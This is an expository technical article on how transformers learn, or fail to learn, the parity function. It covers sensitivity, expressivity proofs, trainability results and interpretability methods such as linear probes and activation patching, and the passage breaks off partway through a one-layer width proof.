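# How Transformers Learn Parity, and Whether the Rule Can Be Found in Their Activations

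## Parity, transformers and three meanings of structure

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. For example, 10110 has three ones, so its parity is 1. Engineers attach a parity bit to stored or transmitted data because it exposes any single flipped bit, and complexity theorists use parity to find the limits of simple circuits. Researchers also study parity in transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models. Transformers have had persistent trouble learning this rule, but when one does learn it, the rule is simple enough that researchers can hope to find it in the numbers inside the model.

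Similarity to known cases doesn't help predict parity, because flipping any one bit changes the answer. Suppose someone knows the parity of every three-bit string except 111 and guesses it from the most similar strings. The three strings one flip away (011, 101 and 110) all have parity 0, but 111 has parity 1. The majority is also 0 among the nearest five strings and among all seven, where the split is four to three. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) proves that whole families of similarity-based predictors fail in the same way. A model that gets the missing case right must therefore have used something other than this kind of similarity.

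### Variants of the task

XOR is the parity of two bits. It equals 1 when they differ: 0⊕0 = 0, 0⊕1 = 1, 1⊕0 = 1, 1⊕1 = 0. Repeated XOR gives the parity of a longer string. For 1011, the steps are 1⊕0 = 1, then 1⊕1 = 0, then 0⊕1 = 1. Parity is the remainder when the number of ones is divided by two, so the order of the bits makes no difference. Some papers, such as *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024), write bits as +1 and −1, which turns parity into a product. If −1 stands for a one, the product is −1 exactly when the number of ones is odd.

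Running parity is the task of outputting, after each bit, the parity of the bits so far. For 1011 the correct outputs are 1, 1, 0, 1. A finite automaton is a machine that moves between finitely many states as it reads symbols. It needs only two states to compute running parity, "even so far" and "odd so far". It switches state when it reads a 1 and stays in the same state when it reads a 0.

Sparse parity, or k-parity, is the parity of k fixed but unknown bits among n. If n is 6 and the relevant positions are the second and the fifth, the string 010011 has sparse parity 0, since both relevant bits are ones, although its full parity is 1. The learner has to discover both which bits matter and how to combine them. A result about one kind of parity task may not hold for another.

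### Why one threshold is not enough

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. No linear classifier computes XOR. Suppose one did, with weights w₁ and w₂ and constant b. XOR is 0 on the inputs 00 and 11, so b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. XOR is 1 on 10 and 01, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, a contradiction. Geometrically, the four inputs are the corners of a square, and opposite corners have the same label. The diagonals cross, so no straight line can separate the two pairs.

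A linear classifier can compute XOR if it receives the product x₁x₂ along with the two bits, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals XOR on all four inputs. It cannot do so from the raw bits alone, so if it succeeds on a network's activations, an earlier nonlinear step has computed a term that serves the same purpose as x₁x₂.

With three bits, it helps to place the eight strings on a line by their number of ones. The table also includes the majority function, which returns 1 when more than half the bits are ones.

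| Count of ones | Strings | Parity | Flips that change parity | Majority | Flips that change majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 001, 010, 100 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 011, 101, 110 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 111 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Along this count line, the majority label changes once, between 1 and 2, so a single threshold at 1.5 separates the two labels. The parity label alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, so reading it from the count takes three thresholds, at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and n thresholds for n bits. An activation that holds the count therefore determines parity, but a single threshold on the count can't recover it. The best single threshold labels counts 0 and 1 as odd and counts 2 and 3 as even, which is right for six of the eight strings, so 75 percent accuracy on three-bit parity is no sign that anything has computed parity.

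### Average sensitivity

The last column of the table leads to a measure called sensitivity. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of single-bit flips that change its output there, and its average sensitivity is the mean of that number over all 2ⁿ inputs. Every flip changes the parity of every input, so parity's average sensitivity is n, the maximum possible. For three-bit majority, 000 and 111 have sensitivity 0 and the other six inputs have sensitivity 2, so the average is (6 × 2)/8 = 1.5.

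The influence of a bit is the chance that flipping it changes the output on a random input. *Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions* (2009) notes that the influences of all the bits add up to the average sensitivity. Each bit has influence 1/2 in three-bit majority and influence 1 in parity.

The gap widens with length, because majority's average sensitivity grows only like the square root of n. Flipping a bit changes the output only when the ones and zeros are nearly balanced, and most long strings are not that close. On 101 bits, majority's average sensitivity is about 8, against 101 for parity. Sparse parity's average sensitivity stays at k however many irrelevant bits surround the relevant ones. By this measure, sparse parity on a few bits is closer to a function that copies its first bit (average sensitivity 1) than to full parity.

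### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which here are bits, and begins by turning each into a vector of numbers, its embedding, with information about its position mixed in. From then on every position has a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, and both add their outputs to the stream instead of overwriting it. If h is the stream before a layer and h′ is the stream after its attention block, then

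h′ = h + Attention(h), and the layer passes on h′ + FeedForward(h′).

An activation is the vector at one position after one layer. The first layer is the one directly after the embedding, though some papers number it zero.

Attention moves information between positions. For each position, an attention head scores the positions available to it, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the vectors at those positions, after a linear transformation. Under causal masking, which most language models use, a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. In its classic form, it applies a linear map, sets negative numbers to zero (ReLU), and applies a second linear map. Most transformers also rescale the vectors, a step called layer normalization that matters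 in some proofs about parity. Finally, a linear output map converts the last activation into a score, or logit, for each possible token, and the token with the highest score is the answer.

The count line shows how these parts might divide the work. If a head gives three bits equal weight, it returns their average: 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Subtract 1/2, and the sign gives the majority. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, use this kind of averaging to show that one layer is enough for majority at any length. Parity needs the feed-forward block to fold the line back on itself. With s for the count, the expression

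ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2)

takes the values 0, 1, 0, 1 as s goes from 0 to 3. That is three-bit parity from three hidden units. The same recipe for n bits needs n units, and it has to separate averages that lie only 1/n apart. Researchers have built transformers by hand that compute parity at every length, but they needed more than this recipe.

The additive stream also makes these models open to inspection. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps what each layer adds unless a later layer removes it. They also point out that rotating every vector in the stream, and adjusting the surrounding matrices to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Single coordinates have no special meaning, so researchers look for directions and shapes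 instead.

### Four ways to look inside

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property of the input, such as its parity. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method. If the probe does well on inputs it was not trained on, the property is linearly decodable at that layer. The model may not use that property, however, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list claims of causal relevance as an improper use of probes. They also recommend a control in which the same probe is trained on randomly assigned labels. If it learns those nearly as well, its accuracy on the real labels mainly reflects the probe's own capacity.

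The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, applies the model's own output map to an intermediate activation. It needs no training, and it gives the answer the model would return if the remaining layers were skipped. If the right answer appears, the layer already holds it in the form the output map expects. A layer may also hold the same information in another form, so the lens can fail to show an answer that is there. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the plain lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of the language model GPT-Neo-2.7B, while a version with a trained correction for each layer did.

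Ablation removes a component, usually by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. If the model then fails, its answers depended on that component, but the failure doesn't show what the component did. This is a particular problem for parity, where removing a head that only carries a bit to the last position ruins the answer just as removing the block that performs the XOR does. A null result is also ambiguous. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that backup components sometimes compensate for an ablated one and make it look less important than it was.

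Activation patching is more selective. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as three runs. For parity, the model first processes a source input, say 111, and the researcher saves its activations. The model then processes a target input, say 110, and outputs 0. In the third run, it processes the target again, but the researcher replaces one activation with the corresponding one from the source run. If the output changes to 1, the saved activation was enough to produce the source's output in this setting.

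Heimersheim and Nanda explain that copying activations from a working run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary for it. If two components feed an AND, restoring only one does nothing, but breaking either one disrupts the behaviour. If they feed an OR, restoring either one is enough, and breaking only one does nothing. If a model computes XOR from separate representations of two bits, patching one bit's representation from a run on 11 into a run on 00 should make it output 1, even though both original runs output 0.

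### Decodable, visible as a shape, or used

"The second layer contains parity" could mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that parity can be decoded from that layer's activations. We learn little from this at the final layer, because a model that answers correctly through a linear output map must have made the answer linearly separable by then. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* reports that separability rises with depth and calls this an indirect consequence of the constraint on the last layer. Decodability is more informative at early layers, where parity doesn't have to be linearly separable for the model to answer correctly.

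A second claim is that the activations form a recognizable shape, such as two clusters for even and odd strings, or a line ordered by count. Unlike a probe's accuracy, a shape suggests a procedure. The activations can also form a shape without parity being linearly decodable. If they lay exactly on the count line, a linear probe for parity would fail. Finding one shape does not rule out others. Barez and colleagues caution that a structure a researcher can find and manipulate may be only one of several ways a model represents the same concept.

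The strongest claim is that the model uses the structure to answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) found that use and decodability do not always occur together in a transformer trained to count shapes in an image. In the middle layers, patching the activation at one object in a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, although probes recovered the count poorly at such positions. In the final layers, probes on object positions passed 90 percent accuracy, but patching there did not change the answer. The model was small and the patching used 20 pairs of images, but one model is enough to show that neither property guarantees the other.

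*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds a similar gap within a single probe. The study splits activations into sparse features and compares those the probe weights heavily with those the model's output is sensitive to. Ablating features that were in both groups flipped the output substantially more often than ablating the same number of features that only the probe weighted heavily.

Parity allows an unusually exact test of whether a model uses the count line. If the model computes its answer from an activation's position on that line, then moving the activation one step along the line should flip the answer, and moving it two steps should restore the original answer.

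## Proofs about which transformers can compute parity

A large enough transformer can compute parity for all strings up to a given length, if only by storing the answers. Proofs about parity therefore concern whether a single transformer, with a fixed width and a fixed number of layers and heads, can compute it for strings of every length. The answer depends on how the transformer's attention weighs positions, how many layers it has and what its position encodings contain.

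### Attention that returns a single position

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) gave the first impossibility result. It applies to unique hard attention, a simplified form of attention in which a head returns only the vector at the highest-scoring position, or at the first of these positions if several tie.

Hahn's proof freezes a few input bits so that the heads always attend to them. Suppose a first-layer head gives position 7 a score of 5 if its bit is 1 and a score of 2 if its bit is 0, and never gives any other position more than 4. If bit 7 is frozen at 1, the head attends to position 7 on every string, so no other bit can affect its output. This is hard to do for the whole layer because every position has its own heads, and a few frozen bits have to work for all of them. Hahn uses a probabilistic argument to show that some choice of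 frozen bits does this while leaving most bits free. Each first-layer activation then depends on a bounded number of bits, so the first layer can be treated as part of the input and the same argument applied to the next layer.

After the last layer, the output depends on at most c bits, where c does not grow with the length n, while a constant fraction of the n bits is still free. On a long enough string, some free bit therefore has no effect on the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the output, so the model is wrong on one of the two strings. The proof assumes almost nothing about the rest of the model, and the activations don't have to be vectors, but it applies only to functions whose value a few bits can't settle. The same kind of transformer can check whether a string is all ones, because a single 0 is enough to show that it isn't.

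Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, get the same result using circuit theory. They prove that any function these transformers compute is in AC⁰, the class of functions computed by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. Furst, Saxe and Sipser had shown in 1984 that parity is not in AC⁰.

A small change to the tie-breaking rule removes this obstacle. If a head averages over all tied positions, it can give every bit the same score and return the fraction of ones. Hao and colleagues point out that such transformers can compute majority, which is also outside AC⁰. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) proves that transformers with averaging attention and floating-point activations stay within TC⁰, a weaker limit because TC⁰ also allows majority gates. This limit does not exclude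 parity, since majority gates can compare the number of ones with each of the n thresholds and combine the results.

### Soft attention and a two-layer solution

Real transformers use soft attention, which gives every available position some positive weight. Hahn proved that this limits their confidence on parity, not their accuracy. If the position codes stay bounded and the other operations are smooth, each position in a string of length n receives at most a constant divided by n of the attention, and flipping one earlier bit moves the final activation by an amount of order 1/n. Flipping a bit also reverses the parity, so the model has to give opposite answers from activations that get closer together as n grows. Its probabilities for "odd" and "even" therefore both approach one half, but the correct answer can still have the higher probability.

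Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer transformer that computes parity correctly at every length. It gives its answer at a classification token in position 0, and the bits start at position 1. If there are n positions in all, the code for position i contains i/n and a sign, which is +1 for even positions and −1 for odd ones.

In the first layer, a head weighs all positions equally and returns k/n, where k is the number of ones, together with 1/n. The feed-forward block at position i then computes

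(1/n) · [ReLU(k − i − 1) − 2·ReLU(k − i) + ReLU(k − i + 1)].

This equals 1/n at position k and zero everywhere else. The block can compare k with i only because k/n and i/n are on the same scale, which is why the construction needs this unusual position code. On the string 10110, n is 6 and k is 3, so the block marks position 3. The bit at that position doesn't matter, because the block uses the position only to represent the value of k.

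The second layer checks whether the marked position is odd. One head gives more weight to odd positions, another gives more weight to even positions, and the model subtracts the second result from the first. For even n the difference is

s = (−1)ᵏ⁺¹ · 2·tanh(c)/n²,

where c is a positive constant that sets how strongly the heads prefer their positions. The sign of s is the answer. With c = 1, the model gives 10110 a 51.1 percent probability of being odd. If n is 100, an odd string gets 50.004 percent. Chiang and Cholak implemented the model, and it was right on every string they sampled, at lengths up to 1,000.

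Layer normalization can restore the lost confidence. It divides a vector by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant. With ε = 0, it scales even a tiny s to full size, and the model can be made arbitrarily confident at any length. Practical implementations set ε above zero for numerical stability, so confidence fades again on long strings.

### Why one layer is never enough

Two layers are also the minimum. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga proved in 2026 that no one-layer transformer of fixed size computes parity on all sufficiently long strings, even with soft attention and a feed-forward block.

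Their proof begins with the output of a head, which is a fraction. The numerator sums each position's vector times the exponential of its score, and the denominator sums the exponentials. If the symbol at the output position is fixed, each term in these sums depends on a single bit. Any function of one bit xᵢ that equals a when xᵢ is 0 and b when xᵢ is 1 can be written as a + (b − a)xᵢ, a polynomial of degree one. Every coordinate of a head's output is therefore a ratio of two degree-one polynomials in the bits.

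The steps after attention don't depend on n. The model mixes the heads, applies a feed-forward block of fixed size and compares two logits. Kozachinskiy and colleagues write these steps as one logical formula about real numbers, with a variable for each intermediate result. For example, y = ReLU(x) becomes "if x < 0 then y = 0, and if x ≥ 0 then y = x", and r = N/D becomes r·D = N. The formula is true exactly when some values of these variables satisfy all the conditions and make the model output 1. The same formula works for longer strings, with different polynomials substituted into it.

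The next step removes the variables. Any formula of this kind is equivalent to one without "there exists", by a theorem of Tarski and Seidenberg. For example, "there exists a y with y² = x" is equivalent to x ≥ 0. This leaves a fixed number of polynomials in the bits, each of bounded degree, whose signs determine the transformer's answer.

Daniel Kane had already proved that the sign of a bounded-degree polynomial in n bits has average sensitivity at most √n times a power of log n. Flipping a bit can change the model's answer only if it changes the sign of at least one of the polynomials. The number of polynomials is fixed, so a bound of the same form applies to the whole model. Parity has average sensitivity n. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a one-layer transformer is limited to about 10 on 100 bits, while parity needs 100. On 10,000 bits, the limit is about 100 and parity needs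 10,000. Majority has average sensitivity of about 8 on 101 bits, which is close to the limit. Because the ignored factors could be large, the comparison shows only that one layer must fail at parity for large enough n, not that it fails at n = 100.

### Four layers with fewer special assumptions

Chiang and Cholak's solution matches this minimum but differs greatly from an ordinary language model. Its position code, i/n, changes at every position when the string gets longer. Causal masking breaks the construction because even the early positions need the count for the whole string. High confidence on long strings requires ε = 0. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, removed the dependence on length with a three-layer construction.

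The 2026 construction by Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga has four layers. It uses softmax instead of hard attention, its position codes don't depend on the input length, it has no layer normalization, and it works with or without causal masking. It still uses the count as an address, but finds that address in a different way.

Suppose first that the count k is at least 1 and at most a small fraction of n. Three layers are then enough, and all the attention that matters is at the last position, which receives information from the whole string even under causal masking. The first of these layers gives weight 1 to each one and a much smaller weight, α/n, to each zero, where α is a small constant. The weighted average of the bits is then

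k / (k + (α/n)(n − k)) = 1/(1 + ρ), with ρ = α(1/k − 1/n).

This average encodes 1/k, which the model can match against the code 1/i, and that code is the same at every length. A plain average would give k/n, which the model could only match against i/n, a value that changes with the length n.

Softmax singles out one position only when its score is much higher than the others, but 1/k and 1/(k+1) are very close when k is large, so the next layer amplifies the signal. It gives position i the weight i^γ, where γ = 10/(1 + ρ) comes from the layer before, and averages the numbers i¹⁰ with these weights. The result is close to n¹⁰ times a fixed function of ρ. In the layer after that, the score at position i is roughly −n¹⁰ times the squared difference between 1/i and 1/k, up to a constant. The score is highest at i = k, by a margin of order n⁶, so nearly all the attention goes to position k.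 The head averages +1 for even positions and −1 for odd ones with these attention weights, and the result is within 0.1 of the correct sign.

The remaining layer comes first and handles strings that have no 1s or too many. It makes a fixed even number M of versions of the string. Each version keeps every M-th bit, starting from a different position, sets the other bits to zero and adds one extra 1. Every version then has at least one 1 but not too many, and the extra 1s cancel in the combined parity because M is even. The other three layers compute the parities of the M versions in parallel, and the last feed-forward block combines them.

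This model stays confident at all lengths without contradicting Hahn's 1/n bound, because the constant in that bound depends on the size of the position codes, which here grow with the position i. One entry is i¹⁰, which reaches 10³⁰ at position 1,000. The construction removes four impractical assumptions, but it requires precise numbers far larger than those in an ordinary embedding.

### Models that grow with the string

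The one-layer impossibility holds only while the model's size stays fixed. Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, worked out how much growth one layer needs. Suppose the layer has h heads and a rational function of degree p, that is, a ratio of polynomials, turns their sum into the answer. The result is a rational function of the bits with degree at most 2hp. A rational function whose sign gives parity must have degree at least n/2, by an older theorem of Paturi and Saks, so

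h · p ≥ n/4.

For 100 bits, the layer needs at least 25 heads with a linear readout, or 5 heads with a readout of degree 5. Wider value vectors do not help. Hsu also shows that if the number of heads and the readout's degree are fixed, the correlation between the layer's answer and parity goes to zero as n grows, so on long random strings the layer does almost no better than guessing. A second bound covers ReLU feed-forward blocks of constant depth. As long as the gap between the outputs for odd and even strings doesn't shrink too fast, the number of heads times a power of the block's width must grow almost in proportion to n.

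One head is enough if the feed-forward block can grow with the length of the input. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) gives such a construction as part of a general theory. A transformer could imitate a finite automaton reading T symbols by using one layer per symbol. The paper calls a solution a "shortcut" if its number of layers grows more slowly than T. Parity needs only one layer. Attention averages the bits read so far, and a padding token takes up part of the attention weight so that the scale is the same at every position. The feed-forward block then maps each possible count to odd or even, using four hidden units to recognize each count. Its width is 8T, or 800 hidden units for strings of 100 bits, and it outputs the running parity at all positions at once. Because the width grows with T, this doesn't contradict the impossibility proof.

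In *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) prove that a one-layer transformer without a feed-forward block needs exactly k heads to compute the parity of a k-bit string, even with unlimited width and precision. Suppose a positive output means "even" and a negative output means "odd". One head cannot compute the parity of two bits, for the same reason that no linear classifier computes XOR. The head's denominator is always positive, so the sign of the output depends only on the numerator, which is a constant plus a function of the first bit plus a function of the second. With k heads, multiplying the output by all the denominators keeps its sign and gives a sum of products of k factors, each of which depends on at most one bit. On k + 1 bits, every product therefore misses some bit, and flipping that bit reverses the sign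 of parity but leaves the product unchanged. Adding up these sums over all strings, with a minus sign for the odd ones, therefore gives zero. A model that computed parity would make this total greater than zero, so k heads cannot compute the parity of k + 1 bits.

To show that k heads are enough, Rajaraman and colleagues give head j the denominator c + j, where c is the count of ones, and choose the numerators so that the sum of the heads alternates in sign. For two bits, the heads (c + 4.75)/(c + 1) and −8.75/(c + 2) fit this recipe:

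| Count c | First head | Second head | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.75 | −4.375 | 0.375 | even |
| 1 | 2.875 | −2.917 | −0.042 | odd |
| 2 | 2.25 | −2.188 | 0.063 | even |

As the count increases, the first head's output falls steadily and the second's rises, but their sum oscillates. All the nonlinearity comes from the division inside softmax.

A transformer's depth can also grow with the input length T. Liu and colleagues show that about log₂ T layers are enough to simulate any finite automaton, with a width that depends on the number of states but not on T. Each symbol acts as an instruction, and for parity a 0 keeps the state and a 1 switches it. The first layer combines the instructions of neighbouring symbols, the second combines pairs of pairs, and so on, without any layer counting the ones. On eight bits, the last position holds the parity of the last two bits after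 the first layer, of the last four after the second and of all eight after the third.

### What each construction would leave in the activations

These solutions all return the right answers, but a researcher who opened the models would find different things inside them.

| Construction | After the first layer | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak, two layers | The fraction of ones at every position, and a mark at the position whose number is the count | A number at the classification token whose sign is the parity |
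| Kozachinskiy and colleagues, four layers | M thinned-out versions of the string | An encoding of 1/count for each version, then an amplified copy, then the M parities and their combination |
| Liu and colleagues, one layer | The scaled count after attention, parity after the feed-forward block | Nothing further |
| Liu and colleagues, about log₂ T layers | Parities of neighbouring pairs | Parities of blocks of 4, 8, 16 and more bits |
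| Rajaraman and colleagues, one layer | A different function of the count in each head, parity only in their sum | Nothing further |

Whether a linear probe can recover parity from a layer can depend on which positions it reads. In the two-layer construction, a linear probe on the classification token after the first layer would recover the count but not parity, as on the count line. A linear probe on all positions together would recover parity, because it only has to add up the marks at odd positions.

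Interventions would distinguish the counting solutions from the tree. A model that stores the count holds different values for the strings 1100 and 0000, and a researcher can apply the test of moving along the count line. In the tree, both strings produce the same instruction at the last position, "keep the state", and there is no count to shift. Replacing the parity of one block with its opposite should flip the tree's answer.

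The averaging shortcut also predicts errors on counts that never occur in the training data, because a feed-forward block that learns the odd-even pattern value by value gets no training on them. Liu and colleagues tested this on transformers trained to report running parity on strings of 40 bits, with ones and zeros equally likely. Accuracy fell as they made ones rarer or more common, and as the count moved away from its usual value. A recurrent network, which updates a stored state after every bit, made no errors on the same strings. The transformers did worse on low counts than on high ones, which pure counting does not fully predict. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate the count with position, because low counts mostly occur early in a string during training. Training with randomly shifted positions improved accuracy on low counts considerably. They present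 counting as a hypothesis and do not claim that their trained networks match the constructions in their proofs.

The impossibility proofs also apply to trained models, since no training method can find weights that do not exist. An existence proof gives one setting of the weights but doesn't show whether gradient descent, starting from random weights, ever gets near it. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same position codes as their exact solution, and none learned parity. Liu and colleagues did get above 99 percent accuracy on strings of 100 bits, in the best of 20 runs, with labels after every bit instead of one label at the end. That accuracy doesn't show which method the model learned, because an eight-layer model with a wide enough feed-forward block has room for both the averaging shortcut and the seven-layer tree that 100 bits require.

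## Why gradient training rarely finds full parity

When Chiang and Cholak slightly changed one parameter of their exact two-layer solution, the loss rose steeply. They suspected that gradient descent could not reach such a solution. Hahn and Rofin proved in 2024 that every transformer that computes parity on long strings is similarly sensitive to small parameter changes, provided it uses layer normalization and its weights and position codes stay bounded.

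### Sharp, isolated solutions

Training adjusts a model's parameters θ, the numbers in its weight matrices, to lower a loss that measures its errors. A solution is sharp if small changes to θ alter the outputs a lot, and flat if they don't. Hahn and Rofin measure sharpness at length n by

S(ρ, n) = average of (T(θ + Δ, x) − T(θ, x))².

Here T(θ, x) is the model's output on the string x, and the average runs over all strings of length n and all parameter changes Δ of size ρ. If the model's answers are exactly +1 or −1, and its vectors have more than twelve times as many coordinates as it has layers, then

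lim (ρ→0) lim inf (n→∞) S(ρ, n) ≥ lim inf (n→∞) as(n)/n − δ,

where as(n) is the average sensitivity of the function the model computes and δ shrinks exponentially with the model's width. The "lim inf" is the lowest level that a quantity keeps returning to as n grows.

For parity, as(n) = n, so the right-hand side is close to 1. A model that outputs 0 for every string also has an average squared error of 1. Any random change to the parameters, however small, therefore leaves a parity model no better, on average, than one that ignores its input, once the strings are long enough. At any fixed length, though, a small enough change may do no harm. For majority, as(n) grows only like √n, so as(n)/n goes to zero and the theorem gives no useful bound.

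To give confident answers, the model has to amplify differences of order 1/n, which layer normalization can do by dividing by a tiny spread. In a simplified case with n = 1,000, the spread is 0.001 and the division amplifies the signal a thousandfold. If a change to the parameters adds 0.01 to the spread, the amplification drops to about 90, and flipping one bit moves the output by less than a tenth of the required amount. Hahn and Rofin prove that the average squared amplification has to grow roughly like √n if the weights stay fixed. Parameters that achieve this are isolated, because nearby parameters compute much less sensitive functions, so gradient training rarely finds them.

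To test the theorem, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on parity, majority, the first bit and the average of the bits. They used fixed lengths from 4 to 30, with ten random initializations for each combination of function and length, and measured sharpness by adding random noise to the trained parameters. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but for the other functions it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. They discarded runs that had not fitted their function, so these results describe the solutions that training found but don't show how often it found one.

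In 39 successful parity runs at length 25, the loss fell suddenly and sharpness rose steeply at the same moment. Sharpness later fell, but not to zero. For the loss to fall gradually, partial solutions would have to lower it, and in parity they do so very little. The parity of 24 of the 25 bits agrees with the full parity on exactly half of all strings, which is no better than guessing.

Hahn and Rofin also tested which function transformers learn when several fit the training data. They drew random functions of ten bits, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings, and used the models' predictions to fill in the rest. The completed functions had lower average sensitivity than the originals. New transformers trained on all 1,024 strings reached flatter solutions for the completed functions than for the originals.

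The theorem applies to transformers without causal masking and doesn't specify the length at which the fragility becomes serious. It describes the loss around a solution, not the path gradient descent takes, so it can't prove that training will fail. It also doesn't cover Kozachinskiy and colleagues' four-layer construction, because that model has no layer normalization and its position codes grow without limit.

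### How much of parameter space computes parity

Average sensitivity can hide large differences between strings. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, use the whole sensitivity spectrum instead, which lists how many strings have sensitivity 0, how many have sensitivity 1, and so on up to n. For three bits, the spectra look like this:

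| Function | Strings with sensitivity 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Majority | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1.5 |
| First bit | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Their main theorem concerns a transformer with L layers and vectors of D coordinates, whose parameters come at random from a bounded region. With probability 1, at every sufficiently large length n, it has at least

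n^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

strings with sensitivity 0. With four layers and 129 coordinates, for example, this is n¹¹. Parity has no such strings at any length, so the parameters that compute it at all large lengths have zero volume, and a random initialization misses them with probability 1.

The proof relies on the same amplification of small signals by layer normalization, which is strong only when all D coordinates of an activation are nearly equal. This requires D − 1 separate near-equalities, which random parameters very rarely produce together when D is large. Otherwise, flipping a bit moves the output too little to change the answer.

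Kövér and colleagues compare random transformers with functions that assign 0 or 1 to each string by a coin flip. Once the strings are long enough, a random transformer almost surely has many strings with sensitivity 0, while a coin-flip function has about a 63 percent chance of having even one. Random transformers therefore don't have low sensitivity just because most functions do.

The theorem applies to models that give each answer with at least a fixed confidence, however long the string. Like parity, the first-bit function and all sparse parities have no strings with sensitivity 0, so the parameters that compute them also have zero volume. Yet transformers easily learn the first bit at ordinary lengths. Zero volume in the limit therefore can't fully explain why parity is harder at, say, 100 bits, where the parameters that compute it may well have positive volume.

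The functions differ more clearly in the experiments at 100 bits. Kövér and colleagues created 500 random transformers for each of four initialization schemes, with two to six layers, and measured their sensitivity spectra on samples of 10,000 strings. Nearly all strings had sensitivity at or near 0. They then trained transformers on 10,000 strings for each function. Every model trained on the first bit or majority learned its function perfectly, and the spectra peaked where they should, at 1 for the first bit and at 0 and about 50 for majority. The parity models had more sensitive strings than the random models did, but they didn't reach the correct spectrum, in which every string has sensitivity 100.

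These runs stopped after ten passes through the data without improvement. Hahn and Rofin saw the model learn parity in a sudden drop in loss, so some runs may have stopped too soon. An unlucky starting point does not determine the outcome either, because gradient descent moves away from it. Kövér and colleagues argue by analogy with Bayesian updating, which cannot give positive probability to a region that started with none, but they acknowledge that training is not exactly Bayesian.

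### Curvature and the degree of a function

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) examines how sharp a solution needs to be. It starts from the fact that any function of bits is a weighted sum of parities over subsets of those bits. The function's degree D is the size of the largest subset in the sum, and its sparsity ω is the number of subsets. Full parity on n bits is a single term, so ω = 1 and D = n.

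Their explicit transformer averages the bits of each subset with attention, turns each average into a parity with the feed-forward block, and adds the results with a second attention layer. They measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each parameter. For their construction, this is at most a constant times

ω · D³.

Doubling the length of full parity therefore multiplies the limit by eight. The feed-forward block has to switch between odd and even D times over an interval of fixed size, so its slopes get steeper as D grows.

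From this they derive a limit on a trained model's error on new strings, which holds if training finds a solution whose weights and curvature are no larger than the construction's. Lintilhac and Shaikh checked this condition on small two-layer, one-head transformers trained on 8,192 examples of functions of degree 1 to 5. The learned solutions met it easily, with curvature about a hundred times lower than the construction's. The gap between training and test error grew faster than linearly with degree, as the theory suggests.

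A high upper limit doesn't prove that a function is hard to learn, so the formula alone can't explain parity's difficulty. The training runs are more direct evidence. Lintilhac and Shaikh couldn't get training to converge above degree 5, and degree 5 took many times longer than lower degrees. Hahn and Rofin's models fitted parity at lengths of up to 30, but they had layer normalization, which Lintilhac and Shaikh's lacked, and they didn't have to discover which bits mattered. Lintilhac and Shaikh also examined models of about 1,000 parameters and found one whose feed-forward block oscillated much like the construction's, but they call such close matches rare.

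### A width limit for one layer

In some models, training can't find parity because no setting of the parameters computes it. Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, give a short proof of this for a model with one layer, one attention head, and a feed-forward readout with h hidden ReLU units. The model has no position codes, layer normalization, or residual connection.

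Without position codes, all zeros look alike to the head, and so do all ones. Let v₀ and v₁ be the vectors that the head reads from a 0 and from a 1, and let Γ be the weight of a 1 relative to a 0. On a string with t ones, the share of attention on the ones is

ρ(t) = tΓ / (n − t + tΓ),

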